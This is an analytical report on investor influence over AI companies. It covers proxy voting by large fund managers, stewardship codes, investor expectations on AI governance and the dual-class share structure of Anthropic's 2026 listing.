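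There is little sign that satisfaction with companies' existing reports caused the decline in support. Companies were disclosing more about AI by 2026, and some investors may have felt they already had the information the filers wanted. If that were the main cause, support for repeated requests should have dropped as disclosure improved. Support for the Amazon request fell by 1.7 percentage points, but support for the training-data request at Meta rose slightly. Satisfaction with existing reports may still explain why most investors vote against these proposals in any given year.

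### How the largest fund managers vote

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 25% of the votes at the annual meetings of S&P 500 companies, according to a 2022 report cited by The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet. If all three oppose a proposal at a company without a controlling founder, the proposal needs two thirds of the remaining votes to pass. If they cast 25% of the votes at Microsoft in 2025 and all opposed the human rights proposal there, its 26.3% support would have been about 35% of the votes from everyone else.

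In 2025, BlackRock voted for 89 of 455 governance proposals from shareholders worldwide (about 20%), but only three of 352 on environmental and social subjects (Morrison, 2026, *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report*). The main reasons it gave for opposing the environmental and social proposals were that companies already had processes to deal with the risks, or that the proposals were too prescriptive.

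Nearly all AI proposals that year concerned social or environmental subjects, so BlackRock must have supported almost none of them. The Daily Signal reports that Vanguard voted for no environmental or social proposals in 2025, so it can't have supported the data-centre request at Amazon that spring, or the training-data requests at Meta and Alphabet, unless it treated them as governance proposals. State Street's votes are less certain because it had not yet published its 2025 figures when The Daily Signal wrote.

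BlackRock's general reasons are hard to test against particular AI proposals. Almost every large developer has some process for managing AI risk, so a fund manager that wants to side with the board can nearly always point to one. The human rights proposal at Microsoft was about whether the process worked, so pointing out that one exists would not answer it. BlackRock may have had a better reason in that case, but its yearly totals don't include one.

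BlackRock held about 355 million votes at Alphabet in 2026, which was only 2.5% of all votes but equal to almost 9% of the Class A votes cast. If BlackRock voted against the training-data proposal, switching its vote would have raised Class A support from 37.7% to about 46%. Another 141 million votes, 1% of the company's total, would have given the proposal a majority of Class A votes, though it would still have lost officially.

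Political pressure may be one reason for the managers' caution. Insurance Journal (2026) links falling support for climate proposals at technology companies to disappointing results and a political backlash against environmental and social investing. It reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also pulled back. Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* says all three dropped references to board diversity from their 2026 voting policies.

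The timing makes this less likely to be the main cause of the fall in support for AI proposals. ESG Dive reports that BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals dropped from over 40% in the 2021 season to about 21% in 2022, 7% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and under 2% in 2025. Most of that drop came before 2024, when AI proposals averaged 21.4% support. Unless BlackRock had treated AI proposals more favorably than others, it had little support left to withdraw. Smaller managers may have reduced their support later. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance found that the ten largest American fund managers were more supportive of management in 2025 than the next 40.

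The largest asset managers also defer to boards on subjects that aren't politically sensitive. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* reports that in one season's contests for board seats at Russell 3000 companies, roughly the 3,000 largest in the United States, Vanguard voted for 8.6% of the candidates who challenged incumbents, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. Shareholder groups also suspect that asset managers avoid upsetting companies that are their clients. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, As You Sow found that several asset managers, including BlackRock, sided with a company's management more often when they had a business relationship with the company. Another possible explanation is that asset managers do more business with well-run companies.

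In February 2025 SEC staff warned that an investor with more than 5% of a company could lose the right to use a short ownership form if it pressed the company to change a policy, for instance by making its votes for directors depend on whether the company agreed. This gives large managers a reason to say less in private meetings, but they can still vote for shareholder proposals, so the warning is at most an indirect cause of the low support for AI proposals.

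### What proxy advisers change

ISS supported some of the more successful AI proposals, including those on misinformation in 2024 and on human rights at Microsoft in 2025. Across the Russell 3000 in 2026, results differed sharply by ISS recommendation, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

Part of that difference would exist without ISS's advice. Its analysts look for proposals that make a good case and address a real gap, and many investors would support those proposals anyway. Isolating the effect of the advice would require comparing similar proposals that received different recommendations. The 2025 and 2026 AI votes don't allow that comparison. Glass Lewis's review of them doesn't list its own recommendations or ISS's, so it is unclear whether the advisers became less favourable as support fell.

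The largest managers have their own voting teams, so advisers probably matter most to smaller investors that can't study hundreds of ballots each spring. If ISS's support led holders of 10% of Alphabet's Class A votes to switch sides, a proposal's official result would rise by only about three percentage points, compared with ten at Amazon.

Politicians have also challenged the advisers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on them. Average support for AI proposals fell by 13.8 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, but 11.6 points of that decline came before the order, so the order can't explain most of it.

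Boards can also win without proxy advisers' approval. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) reports that some proxy advisers and shareholders opposed companies that wanted to reincorporate in Texas, which has tighter limits on shareholder proposals. Nearly all of those companies won their votes, including ExxonMobil, where Engine No. 1 had unseated directors five years earlier.

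## What do large institutional investors expect of AI companies?

Large investors mostly vote with the board on proposals about AI, but many have published views on how companies should handle AI. Some have signed a stewardship code, which commits them to report on their own conduct, and some have issued a statement of what they expect from the companies they own. A voting policy goes further because it sets out when an investor will oppose a director or support a proposal, so a company that ignores it can expect to lose votes.

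### What a stewardship code requires

Britain has had a stewardship code since 2010. The current version, *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It is published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator for audit and company reporting, and joining is voluntary. LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition* counts 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion under management, including 197 fund managers and 75 asset owners, such as pension funds. That sum probably counts some money twice, since a pension fund and the manager it hires can both sign.

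Each signatory to the UK Stewardship Code sends the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) a yearly report on its actions and their results. Every four years it also submits a document describing its policies, staff and conflicts of interest. Its governing body must approve both documents, and its chair, chief executive or chief investment officer must sign them. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026*, a summary of the rules, calls this approach "apply and explain".

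The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) checks whether a report explains how the investor applied the code's principles, not whether its votes were wise. The penalty for a poor report is losing a place on the list of signatories, which might embarrass a manager in front of its clients. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet* (2026), existing signatories who submit a report in 2026 will stay on the list, though new applicants still have to pass. The FRC will contact existing signatories who would otherwise have failed.

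The code never mentions AI, though it lists climate change among the issues that investors should consider. The provision closest to AI risk is a principle on systemic risks, which the code defines as risks that investors can't reduce by diversifying. An AI accident that damaged the whole economy would fit that definition and should worry a universal owner.

But signatories choose which systemic risks to report on, so they don't have to address AI. A manager that ignored AI, wrote about interest rates and voted with every board it met could remain a signatory in good standing, as could one that named AI as a danger, pressed Alphabet about it all year and voted against the board.

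The code is more useful to people who want to check on investors. Under the code, signatories that own shares directly should link to their voting records and explain some of their decisions, so outsiders can compare a manager's votes with its public statements.

### The Norwegian fund

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned about 1.5% of all listed shares in 2024. Its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, published the fund's position on AI in August 2023. *Responsible artificial intelligence* says that boards are accountable for how their companies develop and use AI, and that directors should have expertise in proportion to the risks.

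They also think a company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems, and how those systems "align with human values and intent". It should give auditors and regulators enough information to verify this, and have its systems and risk controls independently checked over time. It should also follow international human rights standards and take particular care over the effects on children and other vulnerable people.

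In the passage most relevant to catastrophic risk, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho call for "additional controls" on AI that could pose particularly severe risks to people, society or the business. They also ask for effective human oversight and control. But they don't say what the additional controls should be, who should decide whether a risk is severe, or what a developer should do if its controls fail. A developer with any published safety policy could therefore claim to meet this expectation.

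The fund also supports regulation and expects to benefit from it as a diversified, long-term investor. A law or international agreement could bind even developers the fund doesn't own.

The fund wants companies to use AI widely and carefully, and it doesn't oppose rapid adoption. In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023), Tangen said that companies that failed to engage with AI would "disqualify themselves as being complete morons". The fund hasn't explained whether wide use or careful use matters more when a developer has to choose. In Reuters' *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho said that boards generally still had a lot to learn.

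### Other investors' expectations

Legal & General, a British insurer and fund manager, published its first expectations on AI in 2023, which it describes as a baseline for governance, risk management and transparency. It presents good governance as a way to secure the gains from AI. It reports that it continued to engage with the four largest American technology companies in 2024.

EOS, part of the fund manager Federated Hermes, talks to companies and recommends votes on behalf of other investors. Federated Hermes' *Meeting the stewardship goals of universal owners* names AI as one of three dominant trends for 2026, alongside climate and geopolitics, and argues that stewardship should cover public policy as well as individual companies. The firm's *Public Engagement Report Q1 2026* covers ways to reduce the risks of AI to children.

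EOS at Federated Hermes advises on more than $2.2 trillion, but it reports that just over 45 people engaged with 994 companies in 2024, or about 22 companies each. That would leave roughly ten working days a year per company, before counting time spent on 14,701 voting recommendations. In that time, a specialist could prepare good questions about a board committee, but would struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a new model properly.

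Smaller British investors have made similar statements. In *Exploring AI risks and opportunities*, the pension provider Scottish Widows wants companies to assign AI oversight to executives or directors, assess their systems for bias and keep people in charge of high-impact uses. It says voting can be an appropriate next step if a company falls short. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* focuses on the environmental and ethical effects of AI.

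### The joint programme on ethical AI

Many investors also work together through the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental goals, started the coalition in 2022. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition had 64 investors, twice as many as at its launch, with $11.3 trillion under management, plus 14 civil society groups, by November 2025. Fidelity International, Boston Common, Candriam and Amundi lead the investors.

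Its members include the Australian managers Macquarie, Magellan, Ausbil, Bell and U Ethical. Legal & General, EOS and the Norwegian fund are not on the member list.

The coalition first asked companies only to publish a set of AI principles. Since 2024 it has also asked how they put the principles into practice, who oversees AI, and whether they assess its effects on human rights. Investors work from a flexible list of questions. The most demanding item is that a company's AI committee should have the authority to veto or change products. In their AI proposals at Alphabet, shareholders never asked for anyone inside the company to have the power to stop a release.

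The table compares these expectations. The columns for Legal & General and Scottish Widows are based on their short summaries, so each investor may ask for more when it meets with companies.

| Subject | Norwegian fund | Ethical AI coalition, including the Australian managers | Legal & General | Scottish Widows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Board accountable, with suitable expertise | Board responsibility and training; a committee able to veto products | A baseline for governance | Oversight by executives or directors |
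| Transparency | Explain design, training and testing | Publish principles and show how they work in practice | A baseline for transparency | Disclose AI use; explainable systems |
| Testing before release | Evaluate limits and consequences of failure; independent checks; no stated timing | Evidence of effective attempts to provoke failures, using outsiders if possible; no stated timing | A baseline for risk management | Bias assessments |
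| Human rights | Follow UN and OECD standards | Regular impact assessments with published summaries | Not named | Follow OECD AI principles |
| Catastrophic risk | Not named, but extra controls for "particularly severe" risks | Not named | Not named | Not named |

### What the coalition achieved

The coalition's main success was getting companies to publish AI principles, which was its easiest request. Of the 44 companies it first approached, 19 published their first principles within about a year and a half. Some told investors privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. This is better evidence of the coalition's influence than the timing alone, although the World Benchmarking Alliance doesn't name the companies.

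OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, which gave every large technology company another reason to publish something about AI. Among 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance had tracked since 2020, the number with AI principles doubled from 15 to 30 by early 2023, when the coalition was only a few months old. Progress has since slowed. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that nine companies published their first AI principles in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024.

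Companies that talk to investors don't always publish AI principles. The chip companies ASML and TSMC were open to dialogue, but neither has published any. Nvidia has a detailed policy on ethical AI but didn't respond to the investor coalition. The principles may also be getting weaker. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, so the newer sets were less likely to mention them.

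By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies on the coalition's list had responded, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. A response could be just an acknowledgement. The 52 include Alphabet and Amazon, although the World Benchmarking Alliance describes their engagement as poor. Apple and Meta are counted as not having responded.

Microsoft was the only one of the five largest technology companies to engage actively, and it gave investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. Telecom companies were much more willing, and 15 of 20 agreed to discuss their AI practices. The coalition's conversations therefore went better with companies that mostly use AI or sell connections to it than with several of those that build the most powerful systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, weren't on the coalition's list.

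The World Benchmarking Alliance concluded that investors should put more pressure on silent companies, for instance by naming them, going directly to their boards or filing shareholder proposals. Several members, including Zevin, Vancity and SHARE, filed proposals for Alphabet's 2026 meeting that were similar to the private requests investors had made without getting a response. They probably decided to file before the Alliance published its advice in December 2025, because proposals were due at around the same time.

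### When proxy advisers will oppose a director

An expectation has more force if a director knows she will lose votes by ignoring it. Legal & General backs its expectations on pay with voting rules. According to its press release, it planned to impose voting sanctions from 2024 at American companies whose executives use corporate jets for private trips. It opposed 62 members of pay committees at British companies in a single year. On AI, its summaries describe engagement rather than voting sanctions.

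Glass Lewis added AI to its American voting guidelines for 2025. It doesn't normally oppose directors because of how they oversee AI or what they disclose about it, but if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, it reviews the board's conduct and may recommend votes against the directors responsible. ISS has a general policy that allows it to oppose directors for serious failures of risk oversight, which could cover an AI accident. Both advisers updated their guidelines for meetings from 1 February 2026. The first ISS changes that Haynes Boone's *Key ISS and Glass Lewis Updates for 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) describes concern executive pay.

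The Glass Lewis policy applies only after something has gone wrong, and only if shareholders are harmed. If a developer released a model that helped criminals steal $10 billion from the public, and the company paid nothing, the policy would give Glass Lewis no clear reason to oppose any director. Glass Lewis could oppose directors if the same company lost $10 billion in a lawsuit over training data. This follows from the policy's purpose of protecting shareholders, but it puts the least pressure on boards when a developer can leave others to bear the damage.

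Few investors seem to have fixed rules on AI. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026), a study for Glass Lewis, reports that 67% of American investors in the firm's 2025 survey judged AI issues case by case, and another 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on them. If each investor gave one answer, at most about 4% had a fixed rule. Deciding case by case lets investors consider the facts of each case, but directors can't know in advance what will lose them investors' support.

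### What boards disclose

Wenger also examined the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large American companies. Of these, 54% disclosed that the board or one of its committees oversees AI, 45% had an AI policy or clearly described one, and 28% had both, so 29% had neither. Among the companies with board oversight, 63% assigned it to a committee, most often the audit or technology committee, and the rest assigned it to the whole board.

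Two of Wenger's examples show that a company with a larger role in AI doesn't necessarily disclose more about how it oversees it. Meta assigned AI to its privacy and product compliance committee, but didn't disclose its directors' skills or any continuing training. The arms maker Lockheed Martin identified directors with AI expertise, described its ethics policy and divided responsibility for AI among three committees. Lockheed had no AI proposals on its ballot, and Wenger suggests that its openness may have helped prevent them. Another explanation is that campaigners focus more on companies with billions of users.

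Oversight is much less common at smaller companies. An ISS review of more than 3,000 American companies found that only 245, or about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI (summarised in Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* breaks down directors' AI skills at 481 companies, so more boards seem to have a director with AI skills than a defined way of using them.

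JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025. *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (2026) reports that about seven in ten large European companies did so by 2026.

Investors may have contributed to this rise, but lawyers, regulators and the growing use of AI would also have pushed boards to say more. A company can also be included in these counts by adding a sentence to its proxy statement. Alphabet's statement that its whole board oversees AI would probably count, though it reveals little about what the directors ask or how often they overrule managers.

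Sodali & Co's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) reviewed the policies and practices of 65 major investment managers and found that investors' expectations were growing faster than companies' disclosures. Sodali advises companies on dealing with shareholders, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Wenger's figures also show a gap.

### How investors with these expectations vote

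The Norwegian fund's clearest AI vote came at Alphabet in June 2026. Before the meeting, it announced that it would go against the board's advice and support Zevin's proposal for a report on government use of the company's cloud and AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that more than 40 investors already supported the proposal. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company.

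The vote matched the fund's stated expectations on human rights and risk management. It also put the fund publicly at odds with the board of one of the world's most valuable companies on a politically divisive subject. Zevin's Marcela Pinilla told Nolan that the announcement showed the concern went beyond "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet".

The fund's votes made little difference to the result. If it held 1.5% of Alphabet's Class A shares, in line with its average holding, it cast nearly 90 million votes, or about 0.7 percentage points of the 6.0% the proposal received. A related proposal had won about 4.5% the year before, so other investors must have supplied part of any increase, and some of them may have followed the fund's lead.

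The fund also supported the proposal for a human rights assessment at Palantir that month, according to those who filed it. Storebrand, a member of the ethical AI coalition, backed the Alphabet proposal too. Its head of sustainable investments, Kamil Zabielski, told Nolan that weak safeguards could lead to legal costs and reputational damage that hurt shareholders in the long run.

Other investors' votes match their stated views less closely. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 49% of American investors said companies should write board oversight of AI into a committee charter or similar document. SHARE proposed that Alphabet do almost exactly that, but the proposal won only about 10% of the votes not held by directors and executives.

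The survey counts small and large funds equally, whereas votes are weighted by shares, so a few large managers could explain much of the difference. Some investors may also have objected to the choice of the audit committee. But an investor's general support for AI oversight doesn't affect its votes if it rejects every specific proposal.

Votes against directors are harder to interpret because the ballot doesn't record a reason. The opposition to Alphabet's chair in 2026, for example, could have had many causes besides AI. There is also no evidence of a broader rise in opposition to directors. Glass Lewis had expected AI oversight to be a leading theme of the 2026 season, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI oversight tops Glass Lewis 2026 proxy season predictions as pressures mount*. But Castro, Çelikmen and Soro (2026) found in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* that votes on directors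 in North America stayed largely the same. A few investors may still have opposed individual directors over AI without affecting the averages.

Public examples of a large investor excluding a developer because of AI are also hard to find. The Norwegian fund owns shares in almost 9,000 companies, and selling its shares in the largest technology companies would be a large bet against the market, so, like an index fund, it has strong reasons to keep its shares and vote them.

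The fund's statements on severe risks haven't been tested in the same way, because the proposals it backed at Alphabet and Palantir were about customers misusing technology. If an investor files a proposal for 2027 requesting a report on dangerous capabilities or loss of control, the fund will have to decide whether that request falls within the "additional controls" it has asked for since 2023.

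## What say do public shareholders have in newly listed AI developers?

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, published the document in late October and listed on Nasdaq in November (Anthropic, 2026). Its founders can outvote its public shareholders, and a trust chooses most of the board. If a proposal on loss of control over AI reached the ballot, the Norwegian fund couldn't decide the result, even if every other public investor voted with it.

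### Five classes of share

Financial Express sets out the company's five classes of common stock, based on a revised prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
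| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders run | One share with 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four people can therefore direct the Class F share. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member of Founder LLC and has no vote in it.

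The prospectus also lists about 1.7 billion ordinary Class A shares for the seven founders, counting some options and stock awards, so their actual share of the votes is above 50.1%.

Founders with super-voting shares lose votes as they sell them. Meta announced in October that it would issue non-voting shares as a dividend to avoid this, and a shareholder sued within a week. Anthropic's founders don't lose votes this way because Class F's percentage of the vote is fixed. If a partner such as Google sells Class N shares to an unrelated fund, the shares generally become voting Class A shares, but their votes come out of the public's 49.9%.

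The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust alone, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter that compares seven drafts. Anthropic added Class F, the founders' share, in a later draft. It said the resulting structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

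### A proposal for a safety audit

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic commission an outside audit of its safety testing. If there are 1,000 general votes, the founders cast 501 of them through Class F. If they oppose the audit, the proposal fails with 499 votes even when every Class A vote supports it.

In practice, the result would look much worse because many shareholders don't vote. If Class A holders cast 400 of their 499 votes and 60% of those support the proposal, it gets 240 of the 901 votes cast, or less than 27%. A newspaper would report a heavy defeat for the audit even though most of the other voters wanted it.

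The founders can also pass the proposal alone. If four of the seven supported it, their 501 votes would carry it against everyone else. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns Class A buyers that they can't change the outcome of such a vote "regardless of how they vote". The proposal would be advisory in any case, so the founders could decline to act on it even if they lost.

Small shareholders will also have to wait. Under Rule 14a-8's holding periods, someone who bought $25,000 of stock at the listing could put a proposal to a spring meeting in 2028 at the earliest. Someone who bought $2,000 of stock would have to wait until 2030, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

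### Removing a director whom the trust chose

Suppose one of the trust's four directors backs the release of a model, and criminals use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. Investors who want to remove the director don't get a vote, and neither do the founders, because only the trust can remove that director.

Investors can write to the trustees, who might agree with them. But the trustees own no part of Anthropic, so they lose no money when the share price falls, and they don't need shareholders' votes to keep their positions. This independence is deliberate, and it makes pressuring the trustees into a cautious decision as hard as pressuring them into a reckless one.

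The trust has no direct right to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can elect four of the seven directors, and a majority of the board can dismiss him. If the trustees wanted him replaced and their directors refused, they could remove those directors and elect four who agreed. It is unclear whether they would ever do so, since the trust was slow even to fill its seats. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record before the listing, answered "Kinda" when he asked whether it really elects a majority of the board.

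### Electing another director

Class F and Class A holders elect the remaining three directors together. When The Straits Times described the filing in September, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, held two of those seats, and Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

Public shareholders could not vote Dario Amodei off the board without help from his fellow founders. Suppose investors who think the company is moving too fast nominate someone to replace him. If every Class A holder votes for the challenger and the founders stick with Amodei, he wins by 501 votes to 499. If four of the other founders turn against him, he loses his seat even if every outside investor wants to keep him, though he would remain chief executive until the board decided otherwise.

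The one exception is that if the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's, which gives the public the casting vote. The founders can't tie if all seven vote, but suppose one has left and the others divide three against three. If Class A holders cast 300 of their 499 votes for the challenger, about 301 of the 501 Class F votes also go to the challenger, who wins with roughly 60%.

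### When the founders' share lapses

A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause". Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the special votes start to lapse, and a transition period follows. The votes have no fixed expiry date. Because successors count, the share could outlast the original seven founders, and it might well last for decades.

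Once Class F has gone, Class A holders will decide general votes on their own. The audit proposal that won 240 of 400 Class A votes would then pass with 60%. Public shareholders would also choose three directors, and the trust would still choose the other four. KSL reports that the directors will then have staggered three-year terms. If one of the public's three seats comes up each year, shareholders will need three annual meetings to replace all three directors.

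Large American companies have mostly moved from staggered board terms to electing every director every year. Staggered terms make a company harder to take over, and Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian governments or criminals gaining control of powerful AI. A public majority that wanted more caution would face the same delay in replacing the board as a hostile bidder.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of its Class T share. If the share passed to someone not committed to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weaker than it sounds because the new holder would choose most of the people who interpret that purpose.

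### The letters before the listing

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Dario Amodei in mid-October, asking him to pause Anthropic's IPO until the company had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* quotes his complaint that the company was "proceeding headlong". Amodei had called for slower frontier AI development a month earlier, and Levine argued that he should be as cautious about when to list the company.

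Levine oversees city pension funds with about $330 billion, of which around $7 million was in Anthropic through private equity holdings. But some of the funds' money tracks the Russell 3000, an index that Anthropic could join after listing. A spokesperson told AFP, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that the funds would then "automatically become long-term investors". If $100 billion followed the index and Anthropic made up 1% of it, the funds would own $1 billion of the stock, more than 140 times their earlier stake.

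This explains why Levine wrote before the listing. He also argued, according to 金融界's Chinese news article *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026), that a catastrophic accident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, and that teachers and firefighters who never chose the stock would bear part of the loss.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by contacting Levine, but gives no outcome. On 15 October, within a day or so of the letter, Anthropic also announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, would get the same access as an employee to assess its risks. Levine probably deserves little credit for this substantial concession to outside scrutiny, because Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in September and the company could hardly have negotiated the arrangement overnight.

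Anthropic published its prospectus less than two weeks later. Levine repeated his warning in early November, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, and the company listed that month anyway.

Six state financial officers also wrote in November, asking for a safety plan, an end date for the founders' special votes, and estimates of the effects of delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. The last request is the most original in either letter, because it would have given investors an estimate of what caution would cost.

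Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. By a rough calculation, if a six-month delay stopped all growth and the company then resumed that pace, its revenue at any later date would be about 52% lower than without the delay, for as long as growth continued at that rate. This is close to a worst case, because customers would keep paying for existing models and no company grows at 45% a quarter for long. Anthropic could make a far better estimate than any outsider, and a shareholder who had it could decide how much revenue she was willing to give up for safety.

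Regulators had more visible success in changing the prospectus than investors did. The Legal 500's lawyer noticed that, between drafts, the company had removed a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and added caveats to its revenue figures. He attributes these edits to SEC staff, though their letters were not yet public. The edits protect investors from exaggerated claims about growth but do not address safety. The founders' 50.1% remained in the revised prospectus.

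### Was a pause in the listing worth asking for?

Levine's best argument is that investors have more leverage before a listing than after it. Before listing, a company wants investors' goodwill and can still rewrite its charter fairly easily. Afterwards, index funds have to buy its shares, and the founders don't need to offer them anything. A listed company also faces the market's reaction every quarter, which might make a slow, careful year harder to defend.

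Postponing a listing doesn't postpone research, though. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its operating loss for the first half of 2026 as only $693 million, so it could have stayed private and trained new models for some time. Its cash would not have lasted indefinitely, since NDTV Profit puts its cloud liabilities at $750 billion, almost six times as much, but private investors had also been willing to fund it. Google and Broadcom alone agreed to buy $72 billion of its notes while the SEC was reviewing the drafts.

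The listing also required Anthropic to publish its accounts, its risks and the terms of its share classes, which it could have kept private otherwise. It also lowered the stake shareholders need to sue over how the company balances profit and public benefit. The threshold is now $2 million of stock, which New York's pension funds would easily pass through an index fund. Such a suit would be hard to win, but it's one of the few powers public shareholders have at Anthropic without the founders' consent.

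### A shield against both kinds of shareholder

Anthropic's case for its structure starts from the fear that investors will want it to hurry. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the company wanted to develop AI without having to cut corners for profit. The company tells investors in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, and that it may slow or stop development if its safeguards can't keep up with the risks. It also describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

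The company can cite two decisions as evidence that its founders have been cautious. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, and it chose not to build image and video generators, which would have made money. But it made both choices before the Class F share existed, so they are much weaker evidence that the founders need 50.1% of the votes to remain cautious.

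The founders have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. At the opening price of $111.50, each held stock and awards worth about $27 billion, so each would give away about $22 billion and keep more than $5 billion. The pledge reduces their personal reward for hurrying, but it is still large. They may also want the share price to rise so that the charities receive more.

The officials object that nobody can correct the founders if they change. A structure that stops impatient investors from speeding the company up also stops worried ones from slowing it down. Meta's example should trouble Anthropic's defenders. For years Meta's shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings, where Zuckerberg could outvote them, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over it. Nobody can show that losing a vote would have made Meta change its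 products, but the shareholders had identified a real danger and couldn't make the company deal with it.

Which mistake is more likely depends on whether the founders or the public are more cautious, and for now the founders probably are. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have seldom won more than about a third of outside votes, and none of those proposals was about catastrophic risk. Small investors on the website Stocktwits were "extremely bullish" about Anthropic after it listed, according to Asianet Newsable, which suggests they don't want the company to slow down. If these shareholders had control, they would be more likely to ask for faster growth than for an audit.

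That could change after a serious accident, or once the founders have spent ten years running one of the most valuable companies in the world. This is a good argument for an end date, even for someone who trusts the founders today. The counterargument is that impatient investors would then know how long they have to wait, and the wait might end in the years when the models are most dangerous.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has a different worry, which applies more to the trust than to the founders. He told Fortune about Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept power over the ice cream maker's social mission after Unilever bought the company. When Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week and more than a fifth over six months, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever securities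 from their pension funds. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" because the board could do great damage to Unilever and was hard to remove.

Other news will also have moved Unilever's shares over six months, so the boycott can't explain the whole fall. Someone afraid of an AI catastrophe would also see what Fried considers a defect as the purpose of the trust. A trustee who had to resign whenever a decision cost shareholders a fifth of their money could never stop a profitable but dangerous model. Fried's objection is stronger if the trustees are wrong about the danger or use their position for unrelated causes.

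The deal lawyer thinks buyers have little to complain about because Anthropic disclosed the founders' control before it sold shares to the public, the price reflects that control, and anyone who dislikes the terms can buy something else. He contrasts this with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders ended up in court after trying to increase their control seven years after its listing. His argument works for investors who choose their own shares, but not for a New York teacher whose pension fund follows an index.

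Anthropic could have let Class A holders alone decide advisory proposals at almost no risk to its mission, which is another weakness in the company's case that neither side seems to have pressed. The trust already keeps most of the board out of investors' hands. Class F gives the founders control over three more seats and helps them block an unwanted merger. A cautious founder has good reason to guard binding decisions like these. But most shareholder proposals are only advisory, so if the public voted for faster releases, the board could ignore the result. Anthropic's tie-breaking clause already hands some votes to the public, so its lawyers evidently know how to write such a rule. The vote on the audit proposal would then have shown what investors thought, without obliging anyone to act on it.

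### SpaceX and OpenAI

Levine had tried a similar approach at SpaceX. In May 2026 he wrote to the company with Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, and Marcie Frost, who runs CalPERS. They oversee more than $1 trillion between them. NYC Comptroller (2026) lists their main requests:

- one vote per share, or a date on which the super-voting shares would expire
- a board with a majority of independent directors, and different people as chair and chief executive
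- no compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims
- independent review of deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies

They were concerned that Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chair, with an effective veto over his own dismissal. Their announcement of the letter did not mention AI safety. SpaceX listed in June with Musk's control intact.

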